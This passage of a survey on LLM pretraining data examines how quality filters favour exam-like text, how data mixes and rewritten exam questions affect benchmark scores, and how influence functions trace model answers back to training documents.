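Searches of real corpora are consistent with the haystack result, though they don't isolate the filter either. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents an exact-text search tool for very large corpora, reports that 27.7% of MMLU questions are contaminated in DCLM-baseline, the corpus that the DCLM filter produced. Its related web page, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists 28.4% for DCLM-baseline and 9.0% to 13.5% for six unfiltered crawls from 2025. DCLM-baseline also draws on about a decade of crawls, which gives each question more chances to appear.

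The share of documents that contain a benchmark question is a better comparison because it doesn't automatically rise with the size of the corpus. *DataComp-LM* reports the share of documents that contain the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options. It was 0.007% in DCLM-baseline, 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu and 0.001% in Dolma 1.7, another open corpus. The first two shares are seven and nine times Dolma's, which is roughly the difference one would expect from the haystack test. However, this matching rule produces many false matches, and Dolma differs from the other two in more than its filter.

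### What the scores measure

Calling these scores "quality" suggests that the filters look for pages resembling a set of good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that filters trained to separate good examples from web pages work mainly by discarding bad pages. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

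where *p*_good and *p*_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose that solved exercises make up 4% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, while long explanatory articles make up 30% and 3%. The exercises have a ratio of 40 and the articles a ratio of 10. The exercises rank higher, although the articles are far more typical of the good set.

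Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on data filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of good examples for the filter, including OpenHermes with Reddit explanations. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC's easier questions. As filtering became stricter, the models first got better at predicting the good examples and then got worse, except when those examples were ARC questions. If the filter worked by finding text like the good examples, the models should have kept getting better at predicting them.

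The haystack questions had no menus or advertisements, so a penalty for poor pages would partly explain their high ranks. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaperon filter also penalises poor pages and did not push the same questions up. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the pages with the highest scores were closest to benchmark questions in a map of their content. A filter can remove a lot of junk and still favour exam-like text among the remaining pages.

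They also tested whether the score behaves like a general measure of quality. If it did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. This mostly happened when they varied quality artificially by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked documents with a classifier. They conclude that the score is closer to a preference for certain styles or subjects.

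Filters that agree more with human readers don't necessarily select better training data. For *DataComp-LM*, 16 students and professors in AI judged 499 documents. A filter that prompted a language model to judge whether each page was useful matched their judgements better than the fastText filters did, but selected worse training data. The fastText filters that selected the best and worst training data matched the readers about equally well.

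Style alone can change whether a page passes the FineWeb-Edu filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 7% of documents would go from rejected to accepted according to the paper's summary, or 6% according to its detailed results. One tea review rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass.

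Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the original ratings. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Worked solutions, bare answers and boilerplate

None of these studies scored the same question with a full solution, with only the answer, and with the answer locked. Their results still support some conclusions about each version separately.

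The evidence is strongest for worked solutions. The FineWeb-Edu prompt lists exercises with solutions as a reason for a fourth point, and the ten GSM8K questions in the haystack included their working. Those solutions were cleanly written, but a student's answer on a homework forum may have spelling mistakes, missing symbols and half-finished sentences. Tidier prose raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested, so a correct but messy solution could easily score lower than a well-written page that teaches less.

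The MMLU questions are more useful for studying bare answers, because their reference solution is just the correct option. The DCLM filter still ranked them in the top 5%, so a page can score well without an explanation. The wording of the questions may have been enough. An answer key on a separate page lacks that wording, and the haystack contained no pages of that kind.

Many bare answers never reach the FineWeb-Edu classifier because FineWeb's rule against short lines removes plain answer keys, as does a rule that drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. The short-line rule, with its limit of 67%, can also remove whole practice tests. If each question in a test has one long line, four short options and a short answer line, 83% of the lines are short and the rule removes the page. Adding one long line of explanation to each question lowers the share to 71%, which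 is still too high. Adding two lowers it to 63%, and the page passes. Godey and colleagues added their questions after these rules had run, so the full FineWeb process might have removed some of them.

An answer key at the end of a long worksheet probably has little effect on either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM score. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so if the pipeline cuts off longer pages, a key past that point doesn't affect the score. The DCLM filter averages over the whole page, and 20 answer letters make up only 2% of a 1,000-word worksheet.

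The evidence on boilerplate is mixed. The falls in Truncated and Content Listing suggest that both filters tend to remove pages that are mostly navigation. FineWeb also drops pages in which repeated lines contain at least 10% of the characters. If a page has ten questions of 80 characters, each followed by the same 30-character "unlock" notice, the notices make up about a quarter of the text, so the rule removes the page. A page with one locked question has only one notice, so the rule doesn't apply.

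The DCLM filter may be less sensitive to leftover menus than its developers intended. For negative examples, they used random web pages extracted with trafilatura, which removes more boilerplate, and thought this might stop the classifier from relying on boilerplate. But they later applied the filter to pages extracted with resiliparse, which keeps about 10% more text. The classifier may therefore have seen too few sign-up notices in its negative examples to learn to give pages with them lower scores.

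FineWeb-Edu's classifier can also give a high score to a page that lacks the material it describes. One example from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz is a sales page for a classroom worksheet on binary code. The page advertises a hidden message for students to decrypt and suggests using the worksheet for homework, but it contains neither the message nor the exercise. The classifier gave it 4.17, well above the cutoff of 3.

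## Training experiments that add or upweight such text

Models usually score higher on exam-like benchmarks after training on more science pages, academic writing or cleaned-up exam questions. It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from exam and homework text itself, because the experiments also change other things, such as the subject matter or who wrote the explanations. Several results also suggest that part of the gain comes from familiarity with a benchmark's format or vocabulary.

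### Choosing a mix of pages for a benchmark

Wettig and colleagues used their WebOrganizer labels to look for the mix of page types that would most help a model on MMLU or HellaSwag. They made 512 random mixes of the 24 formats and trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each. They gave each model a prompt with five solved examples and measured its loss on the correct answer to the next question, using questions from outside the test sets. They then fitted a regression to predict the loss from the mix and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. They did the same for the 24 topics.

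The search capped each category at 6.5 times its original share so that no page would have to appear twice. In the mix for MMLU, academic writing rose from 2.7% to 16.8% of the text (6.2 times its original share) and Q&A forums from 0.8% to 2.4% (3.0 times). In the mix for HellaSwag, tutorials rose from 3.6% to 20.2% and Q&A forums fell to 0.5%.

The share of Q&A forums tripled but rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which is weak support for exam and homework text. Academic writing, which covers research papers, theses and literature reviews, gained 14.1 points. The best topic mix for MMLU raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 26.3% and reduced Education & Jobs, which probably leaves out most homework pages, from 5.5% to 4.4%.

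Wettig and colleagues then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens of the chosen mixes. The table gives the models' accuracies in percent, with the FineWeb-Edu filter for comparison.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
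| Format mix for MMLU | 32.0 | 56.3 | 66.2 | 36.9 | 52.2 |
| Topic mix for MMLU | 32.3 | 52.7 | 70.2 | 38.7 | 52.1 |
| Both mixes for MMLU | 33.2 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 53.0 |
| Format mix for HellaSwag | 31.1 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 35.8 | 52.7 |
| Both mixes for HellaSwag | 30.2 | 61.4 | 64.4 | 35.2 | 53.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 54.2 |

All the MMLU scores are low, given that guessing would score 25%, and they have no error bars. The larger changes on ARC are more informative. On ARC's easier questions, changing the topics raised accuracy by 8.0 points and changing the formats raised it by 4.0, so subject matter seems to have mattered more than page type for these school science questions. Every mix for MMLU also lowered the HellaSwag score, so the improvement was not general.

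The FineWeb-Edu filter produced higher MMLU scores than the data mixes designed for that benchmark. When Wettig and colleagues combined the filter with a mix chosen for both benchmarks, the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, but the MMLU score stayed almost the same, at 34.2%. The filter may already provide most of the MMLU gain that a better mix could add at this scale.

### Shared vocabulary as an explanation

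A benchmark score can also rise because the training text uses the same words as the questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the match in vocabulary with a quantity called unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

*Q*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of all the words in a benchmark, and *P*(*w*) is its share of the words in the training corpus. A lower value means a closer match. The measure ignores word order, so a worked solution and the same words in random order get the same value.

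Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in DCLM-baseline by how much each one improved the match with seven benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the top 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the documents and from the full set, repeating each run three times. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose each time the selection became stricter, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks did not follow this trend.

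If a word makes up 1% of a benchmark, doubling its share of the training text lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.01 bits, which at this slope would correspond to 0.14 points of accuracy. A collection of exam pages changes the shares of many such words and phrases at once, such as "photosynthesis" and "which of the following", and could raise scores noticeably.

The experiment shows that a selection rule that ignores questions, answers and explanations can still improve scores on a targeted set of benchmarks. Better scores from training on exam pages are therefore not enough to show that their format helps. But the experiment doesn't show that vocabulary alone causes the gain. Pages that contain "photosynthesis" often explain it, so selecting for words also selects for knowledge.

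### Exam questions with rewritten answers

*MAmmoTH2*, the 2024 search for exam-like pages described in the first section, is the closest experiment to training on exam and homework text alone. Yue and colleagues started the search with 100,000 problems from quiz websites and used GPT models to pick out promising sites.

The 30% of documents that contained question-answer pairs yielded about 5 million pairs. Yue and colleagues gave these to two language models, Qwen-72B and a Mixtral model, which tidied the wording and added reasoning steps when the answer had none. The resulting dataset, WebInstruct, has 10 million pairs and roughly 5 billion tokens. By their count, 87% of the pairs came from exam-style sources and 13% from forums. They removed any page that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer in their test benchmarks.

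Several base models were trained on WebInstruct. Mistral-7B, which is weak by current standards, improved from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH and from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K. Its gains were smaller on the harder ARC questions (74.2% to 81.7%) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly (55.7% to 58.6%). The newer Llama-3-8B gained 14.5 points on MATH but only 1.0 on BIG-Bench Hard. The gains were largest on maths problems, which make up 68% of WebInstruct.

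These gains are much larger than those from WebOrganizer's mixes, but they don't show what a model would have learned from the original web pages. In an early trial, Yue and colleagues trained on the 18 million raw documents and got only "limited gains", though they did not publish the scores. That trial is still more relevant to ordinary pretraining, which uses pages as the crawler and extraction software left them.

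Several changes separate the raw pages from WebInstruct. The pipeline discarded the 70% of documents without a question-answer pair, stripped advertisements and menus from the rest, and had language models write missing explanations. The final training also computed the loss only on the answer tokens, which worked better than computing it on the whole text. Any of these changes could account for much of the difference.

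The model-written explanations are the most serious confound. In one pair extracted from an exam site, the question was to find the distance from a point to a line, and the answer was only the correct result, 61√(2/905). The rewritten answer states the distance formula, substitutes the numbers, and then gives that result without doing the arithmetic. Most of the method in that example comes from the model that rewrote it.

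A supplied answer can also mislead the rewriting model. In another pair, the question was which of four remarks was *not* biased language, and the answer key gave a remark containing an expression for being cheated that derives from a slur against Roma people. The model kept this answer and added an explanation defending it. Yue and colleagues list the example among their good cases, so checking whether an answer sounds well explained can miss an error already in the key.

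Human reviewers also checked 50 rewritten pairs and found that the rewriting had improved 78% of them and introduced false content into 10%. With such a small sample, the true rate of new errors could be from about 3% to 22%.

Yue and colleagues compared two rewriting models by training Mistral-7B on pairs rewritten by Qwen-72B alone and on pairs rewritten by Mixtral alone, for the same number of steps. The Qwen version scored 60.6% on MMLU's science and maths subjects, and the Mixtral version scored 56.5%. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, the Mixtral version scored higher, with 26.1% against 23.5%. Both versions began with the same kind of web questions, so the differences come at least partly from the rewriting.

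Mistral-7B also made a large gain without web exam questions. It averaged 53.4% over seven benchmarks after training on public instruction datasets, which contain a lot of text written by GPT models, compared with 52.8% after training on WebInstruct. The comparison is uneven because the public datasets include problems derived from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, but it does show that WebInstruct's score alone can't establish a special benefit from web exam text.

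A comparison within WebInstruct gives some evidence that study sites are better training data than forums. The base model scored 47.4% on GSM8K. Training on pairs from education sites raised the score to 58.0%, while training on pairs from forums raised it to 51.0%. On MATH, the results were nearly equal, at 24.8% for education sites and 24.0% for forums. The full dataset has far more education pairs than forum pairs, so the GSM8K gap may partly reflect the amount or variety of data.

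No subject group gave the best scores on both maths tests. Maths pairs gave the best MATH score, 27.3%, but only 52.9% on GSM8K. Pairs from outside maths and science gave the best GSM8K score of the three subject groups, 59.4%. If those pairs contained little arithmetic, the model must have gained something else from them, perhaps practice in answering in steps. Training on maths pairs alone also reduced the ARC score from 77.6% to 74.1%, so training on one kind of schoolwork can make a model worse at another.

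### Late training on maths and science pages

Unlike *MAmmoTH2*, *Essential-Web v1.0* compared maths corpora without having a language model rewrite the pages. It first trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text from DCLM-baseline. It then continued training separate copies on 80 billion tokens of different data while reducing the size of the training updates to zero, much as developers do in midtraining. One copy continued on the general text as a baseline.

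The table shows accuracy in percent with standard errors. In the first column, "ranked" means the developers chose the pages that scored highest on the classifier used to build FineMath.

| Data for the last 80 billion tokens | Size of the corpus (billion tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | Maths subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath 3+ | 32 | 26.4 ± 1.4 | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 1.5 |
| *Essential-Web* maths pages, ranked | 34 | 22.4 ± 1.3 | 11.5 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 1.5 |
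| *Essential-Web* maths pages, chosen by label | 29 | 21.3 ± 1.3 | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 1.5 |
| OpenWebMath | 12 | 14.6 ± 1.1 | 9.3 ± 0.4 | 29.9 ± 1.5 |
| MegaMath Web, top 10% | 30 | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 7.9 ± 0.3 | 29.9 ± 1.5 |
| General web text | about 3,600 | 4.8 ± 0.7 | 4.4 ± 0.3 | 27.0 ± 1.4 |

Maths pages clearly improved scores on problems that need a calculated answer. They had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice maths questions, where most scores were within about two standard errors of one another.

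The comparison is complicated by how often each dataset was repeated. Training on 80 billion tokens takes 2.5 passes through FineMath but nearly seven through OpenWebMath, and models usually learn less from repeated text. Repetition can't fully explain the results, though, because MegaMath's top tenth is almost as large as FineMath, yet the model trained on it did worse than the one trained on OpenWebMath.

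FineMath is the corpus most likely to contain a lot of school-style solutions, because its classifier targets high-school and early undergraduate maths. But the classifier selects pages by level, not by whether they solve a problem step by step. The target level also doesn't fully fit the results, because FineMath's lead over OpenWebMath was proportionally larger on GSM8K than on MATH, even though GSM8K's arithmetic is easier than high-school maths. Worked solutions could explain this, but the comparison includes no count of them.

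The FineMath classifier made little difference when the developers used it to choose among pages already labelled as maths. Training on the pages it chose gave a GSM8K score of 22.4%, compared with 21.3% for pages chosen by label alone, a gap smaller than the standard error. FineMath's remaining lead may come from its specialised text extraction, which can preserve equations that a general tool damages, or from its many physics and economics pages.

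*Essential-Web v1.0* also includes a test more relevant to question-and-answer text. The developers selected medical pages by their labels, then made a second version by applying the DCLM filter, which strongly favours benchmark-style questions, as the previous section described. Accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects was 29.5% without the filter and 39.2% with it. In a similar comparison using science and engineering pages, the filter raised the score on MMLU's science subjects from 29.1% to 34.5%.

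Both versions of each selection contained far more than 80 billion tokens, so repetition was not a problem. Four other medical benchmarks, most of them also multiple-choice, rose by only 0.2 to 3.8 points. If the filtered text had simply taught the model how to answer exam questions, those scores should have risen more. The medical MMLU questions may have been closer in difficulty or wording to the pages that the filter kept. The developers had removed text that shared 13 consecutive words with the test questions, but this would not catch a reworded copy.

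### Practice with the task itself

A model might know the material for a test and still score badly because it has had little practice with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much such practice affects comparisons between models. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training, short of training on its questions. This includes choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores, as Wettig and colleagues did, and adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data.

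They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, separating those trained before November 2023 from those trained after. They chose that date because developers began around then to describe adding instruction data to pretraining. Newer models also tend to have used more computation, so the researchers fitted this equation to separate the two effects:

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

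*A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *c* marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *α* is the rate of improvement after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. *θ* was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. The advantage of newer models fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from older models, which improved much more with the extra training than newer ones did.

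Models still differed widely after this adjustment, but pretraining computation explained nearly all of the differences. The equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94.3% before. Some model families that had seemed to score unusually well for their computation no longer did.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received further training on practice data, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This makes it less likely that the original adjustment worked only because of something peculiar to the newer models.

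The format of the test mattered even when its content had nothing to do with school. ARC and HellaSwag are often scored without listing the options, by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage under that method. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks as MMLU-style questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The newer models had probably become better at using lettered options, since memorised MMLU questions would not help with HellaSwag.

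The GSM8K gain is still real, because a model that learns to solve arithmetic problems from 600,000 examples can solve more problems than before. But the result shows that older models could acquire the same ability with little extra training, so a high score is weak evidence of better pretraining in general. The result also doesn't show which data gave newer models this ability. Web exam pages are one possible source, but the examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give from developers' reports are mostly instruction data, reformatted text and data mixes chosen using benchmarks.

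Some of the gains from WebOrganizer's mixes and from the medical pages chosen with the DCLM filter might also disappear if every model had equal practice with multiple-choice questions before the test. The models were small and scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so learning to use the format could make a large difference.

### Solutions with checks and false starts

A worked solution usually shows only the method that worked. The invented solution to the train problem in the first section includes a check of the answer but no abandoned attempt. A student who learns from such pages sees few examples of recovering from a mistake, and the same may be true of a language model trained on them.

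Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to look for four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the desired answer. Checking results and abandoning failed approaches were infrequent in both corpora. The sample covered web maths of all kinds, so these behaviours could be more or less common in homework solutions.

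To test whether the shortage matters, they built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens from OpenWebMath, one from documents with many of these behaviours and the other from documents with almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as a question, a line of thought and an answer, with instructions to preserve the presence or absence of the behaviours. This design isolates the effect of the content better than that of *MAmmoTH2*, because both sets have the same layout, amount of text and rewriting model.

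The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach it a number game called Countdown. The player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without special preparation, Llama had reached only about 30% accuracy on the game, while Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size, had reached about 60%.

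After training on the set rich in checking and backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Llama trained on the control set improved little and still rarely checked its work. Another experiment used example solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for Countdown problems. Solutions with a wrong final answer helped as much as correct ones, provided they showed the same behaviours.

This suggests that answer keys would help little, since they give correct answers without the process of reaching them. A forum thread in which someone corrects a student's error might be more useful than a polished solution. However, Gandhi and colleagues did not compare these kinds of page, and they measured progress on a game rather than on schoolwork. The model that rewrote the pages may also have made the checks clearer than they were in the originals.

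### Isolating exam and homework text

None of these experiments varies the amount of exam and homework text while keeping everything else the same. A direct test could take one corpus and replace its study pages with explanatory prose on the same subjects at the same level. If the model then lost accuracy on exam benchmarks, missing subject matter or a smaller corpus would be an unlikely cause. Another test could keep the questions but delete the answers, which would show whether models learn anything useful from pages with locked answers.

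Giving both models equal practice with multiple-choice questions before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show whether a difference between them is due only to familiarity with the format. Matching the vocabulary of the replacement pages to the originals would address the explanation that Kim and colleagues raise.

The effect of removing study pages could be too small to detect. In a run of 28.8 billion tokens, like those of Wettig and colleagues, the earlier estimates of 0.03% and 5.7% would mean about 9 million or 1.6 billion tokens of study pages. Their format mix for MMLU changed about a quarter of the training text and raised the score by 1.7 points, so removing 9 million tokens would probably make no visible difference to the score.

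A set of that size can still matter if the model trains on it late. Gandhi and colleagues used only 8.3 million tokens, but they trained a finished base model on them and then applied reinforcement learning. An experiment that concentrated study pages late in training would have the best chance of finding an effect, though developers would learn more from it about midtraining than about the same pages scattered through a web crawl.

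## Tracing model answers back to training documents

Data attribution estimates which training documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer, whereas training experiments compare whole mixes of text. The main study to apply attribution to maths questions found a page of worked classroom exercises among the most influential documents for simple arithmetic. But the study didn't compare homework pages with other pages that show the same methods, and later work suggests that attribution scores partly reflect layout.

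### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The direct way to find out is to change the document's weight, train the model again and compare the two versions. Doing that for millions of documents would cost far too much, so the method relies on derivatives of the trained model instead. The influence of a document *x* on an answer is

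*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

- *θ* is the list of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *f*(*θ*) is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. Its gradient, ∇*f*(*θ*), lists how fast *f* changes with each parameter, and the ᵀ turns that list into a row for multiplication.
- *L*(*x*, *θ*) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*) is its gradient.
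- *H* is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

A positive score means that giving the document more weight should make the answer more likely.

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, one that mostly controls the layout of its answers and one that mostly controls the method. Two of its training documents are a bare answer key and a worked solution, with these invented values:

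| | Layout parameter | Method parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the answer's log-probability | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss on the answer key | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss on the worked solution | 0 | −1 |
| Curvature of the training loss | 4 | 0.5 |

The answer key's influence is −(2 × −2)/4 = 1, and the worked solution's is −(1 × −1)/0.5 = 2. If the training set has 1,000 documents, counting the worked solution twice should raise the answer's log-probability by about 2/1,000, which makes the answer about 0.2% more likely.

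Without the Hessian, the answer key would score 4 and the worked solution 1, which would reverse the ranking. The layout parameter's high curvature means that the rest of the training data tightly constrains it, so one more answer key would barely change it.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use an approximation, most often EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from smaller matrices. They usually leave out the attention parameters too. The basic formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but large models rarely reach one. The usual corrections change what the score estimates, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*.

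### Facts and calculations in Command R

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, from across the training run.

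Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 maths questions of types that it solved at least 80% of the time. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The larger one did the same slope questions and solved equations such as 5*x* + 21 = 91. The researchers prompted the models to answer the maths questions step by step, and the scores covered every step. Fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers, but the researchers traced the answers back only to pretraining documents.

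They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample. For factual questions, these documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For maths questions, they found answers to all the steps only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. In both cases, the answers were spread over separate documents.

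This difference could be partly because the sample rarely contained the maths answers. That objection applies least to the arithmetic results. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, found an answer to at least one step in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps, so the missing answers are weak evidence about those tasks.

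The difference between facts and arithmetic is also a matter of degree. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents found to contain an answer to a maths step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 found to contain a factual answer.

Comparing all 5 million scores between questions gives better evidence for a shared method. If a document helps with one slope question because it shows how to calculate slopes, it should help with other slope questions too. In the smaller model, the scores for different slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32. Their correlation with a control question whose answer, the slope, was already in its text was 0.05. Pairs of factual questions mostly showed no correlation.

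Each type of maths question had 190 possible pairs. Ruis and colleagues counted how many of these pairs had a higher correlation than any pair made up of one question of that type and one that needed no reasoning.

| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the control level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Arithmetic | 84 |
| 7 billion parameters | Slopes | 120 |
| 35 billion parameters | Slopes | 138 |
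| 35 billion parameters | Linear equations | 34 |

They conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. Layout affected the other tasks too. Two slope answers with different numbers but identically formatted steps had a correlation of 0.89. Two others used the same formula and reached the same result, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55.

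### School exercises among the top documents

The most influential documents include schoolwork. The clearest example is "PEMDAS Rules Practice 1 Solutions", an answer key named after an American classroom mnemonic for the order of operations. It ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12 and in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contains numbered exercises with worked solutions. Each step has a label such as "Parenthesis" or "Multiply", and each solution ends with a line for the answer.

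The page's text is also damaged. Exponents are no longer raised, so 4² reads as 42, and one solution names its steps without showing the calculations. The page's influence on so many questions therefore probably comes more from the order and layout of the steps than from any particular calculation.

Another influential document is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line. It offers four options, including the correct formula, and gives the right letter without an explanation. A third is a JavaScript function that calculates a slope. Documents with a method for finding slopes appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Only 20 different documents of this kind appeared, 13 with equations and 7 with code. Ruis and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 were school exercises.

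Pages without solutions may also have influenced the answers. The researchers asked a larger model, Command R+, to describe how each top document related to its question. For linear equations, it labelled documents as containing equations that "are not solved" 13,434 times and as containing maths that solves such an equation 2,415 times. The unsolved pages could include unanswered worksheets, but the labels are rough. There were only 10,000 pairs of questions and documents, so some must have received the "not solved" label more than once. Command R+ also applied the label "reasoning traces" to almost everything, and the researchers discarded that label.

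For the smaller model, StackExchange material was 50 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for maths questions as in the training data, and for the larger model it was 62 times as common. A source called Math & Trivia was 24 times as common for the smaller model and 21 times for the larger. For factual questions, Math & Trivia was 27 and 16 times as common, and Wikipedia was 5 and 6 times as common.

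These figures suggest that forum answers play a role, but they don't single out homework forums. Much of StackExchange is about programming, and Ruis and colleagues count it as a source of code. StackExchange and Math & Trivia were also over-represented among the documents that made the maths answers *less* likely. A high multiplier therefore means that a source has strong effects in both directions, so adding more of it might not help.

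Question-and-answer text in a pretraining corpus can come from sources other than study sites. The top document for a question about the world's tallest mountain reads like an exchange with a chatbot. It starts with a request for trivia questions and answers, followed by a numbered list of them.

### Layout and content in the scores

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 questions from RACE, a reading test made from school exams. When they retrained without the 2,500 questions the method ranked as most influential, accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% when they removed 2,500 at random. The method therefore identified useful examples, but this check doesn't show whether their content or their format made them useful.

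Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the effect of a question's content from that of its answer format. They put questions from each of five benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC, into seven answer formats, such as option letters, "True" or "False", and JSON (a structured data format). They then measured how similar the gradients were in direction, with 1 being a perfect match. The similarity was about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format, and about 0 for the same benchmark with different formats.

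The team also examined the training examples that LESS, a selection method that compares gradients, had selected for MMLU. Examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool it came from. If developers used such a method to choose pretraining pages for a multiple-choice benchmark, it might select practice tests because they contain answer letters, regardless of subject.

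These gradients came from fine-tuning examples, and the comparison leaves out the Hessian. As the toy example shows, that omission can make layout look more important than it is. The result therefore doesn't overturn the Command R findings, but it makes a simpler explanation for the classroom page more plausible, namely that its labelled steps look much like the model's own answers.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can identify the documents a model learned from. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts or grammatical patterns. For facts and patterns that only the full model had learned, they checked whether the removed sentences ranked near the top. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed. For facts, the share was never above 35%.

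Many of the other sentences were related to the fact but didn't state it. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris but not France. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, which the researchers attribute to a scaling step that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Flashcards could get the same undeserved boost, though this is less of a concern for the Command R study because all its documents had the same length.

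*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closest to scoring the page types from the earlier sections. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of Common Crawl text and estimated each document's effect on SciQ, a set of science questions. When documents were grouped by WebOrganizer label, knowledge-dense topics and formats such as articles had positive scores, while notices, support pages and FAQs scored lower. This suggests that explanatory prose helps with science questions more than short question-and-answer pages do, but the evidence is weak because WebOrganizer has no label for homework and FAQs are usually about a product or service.

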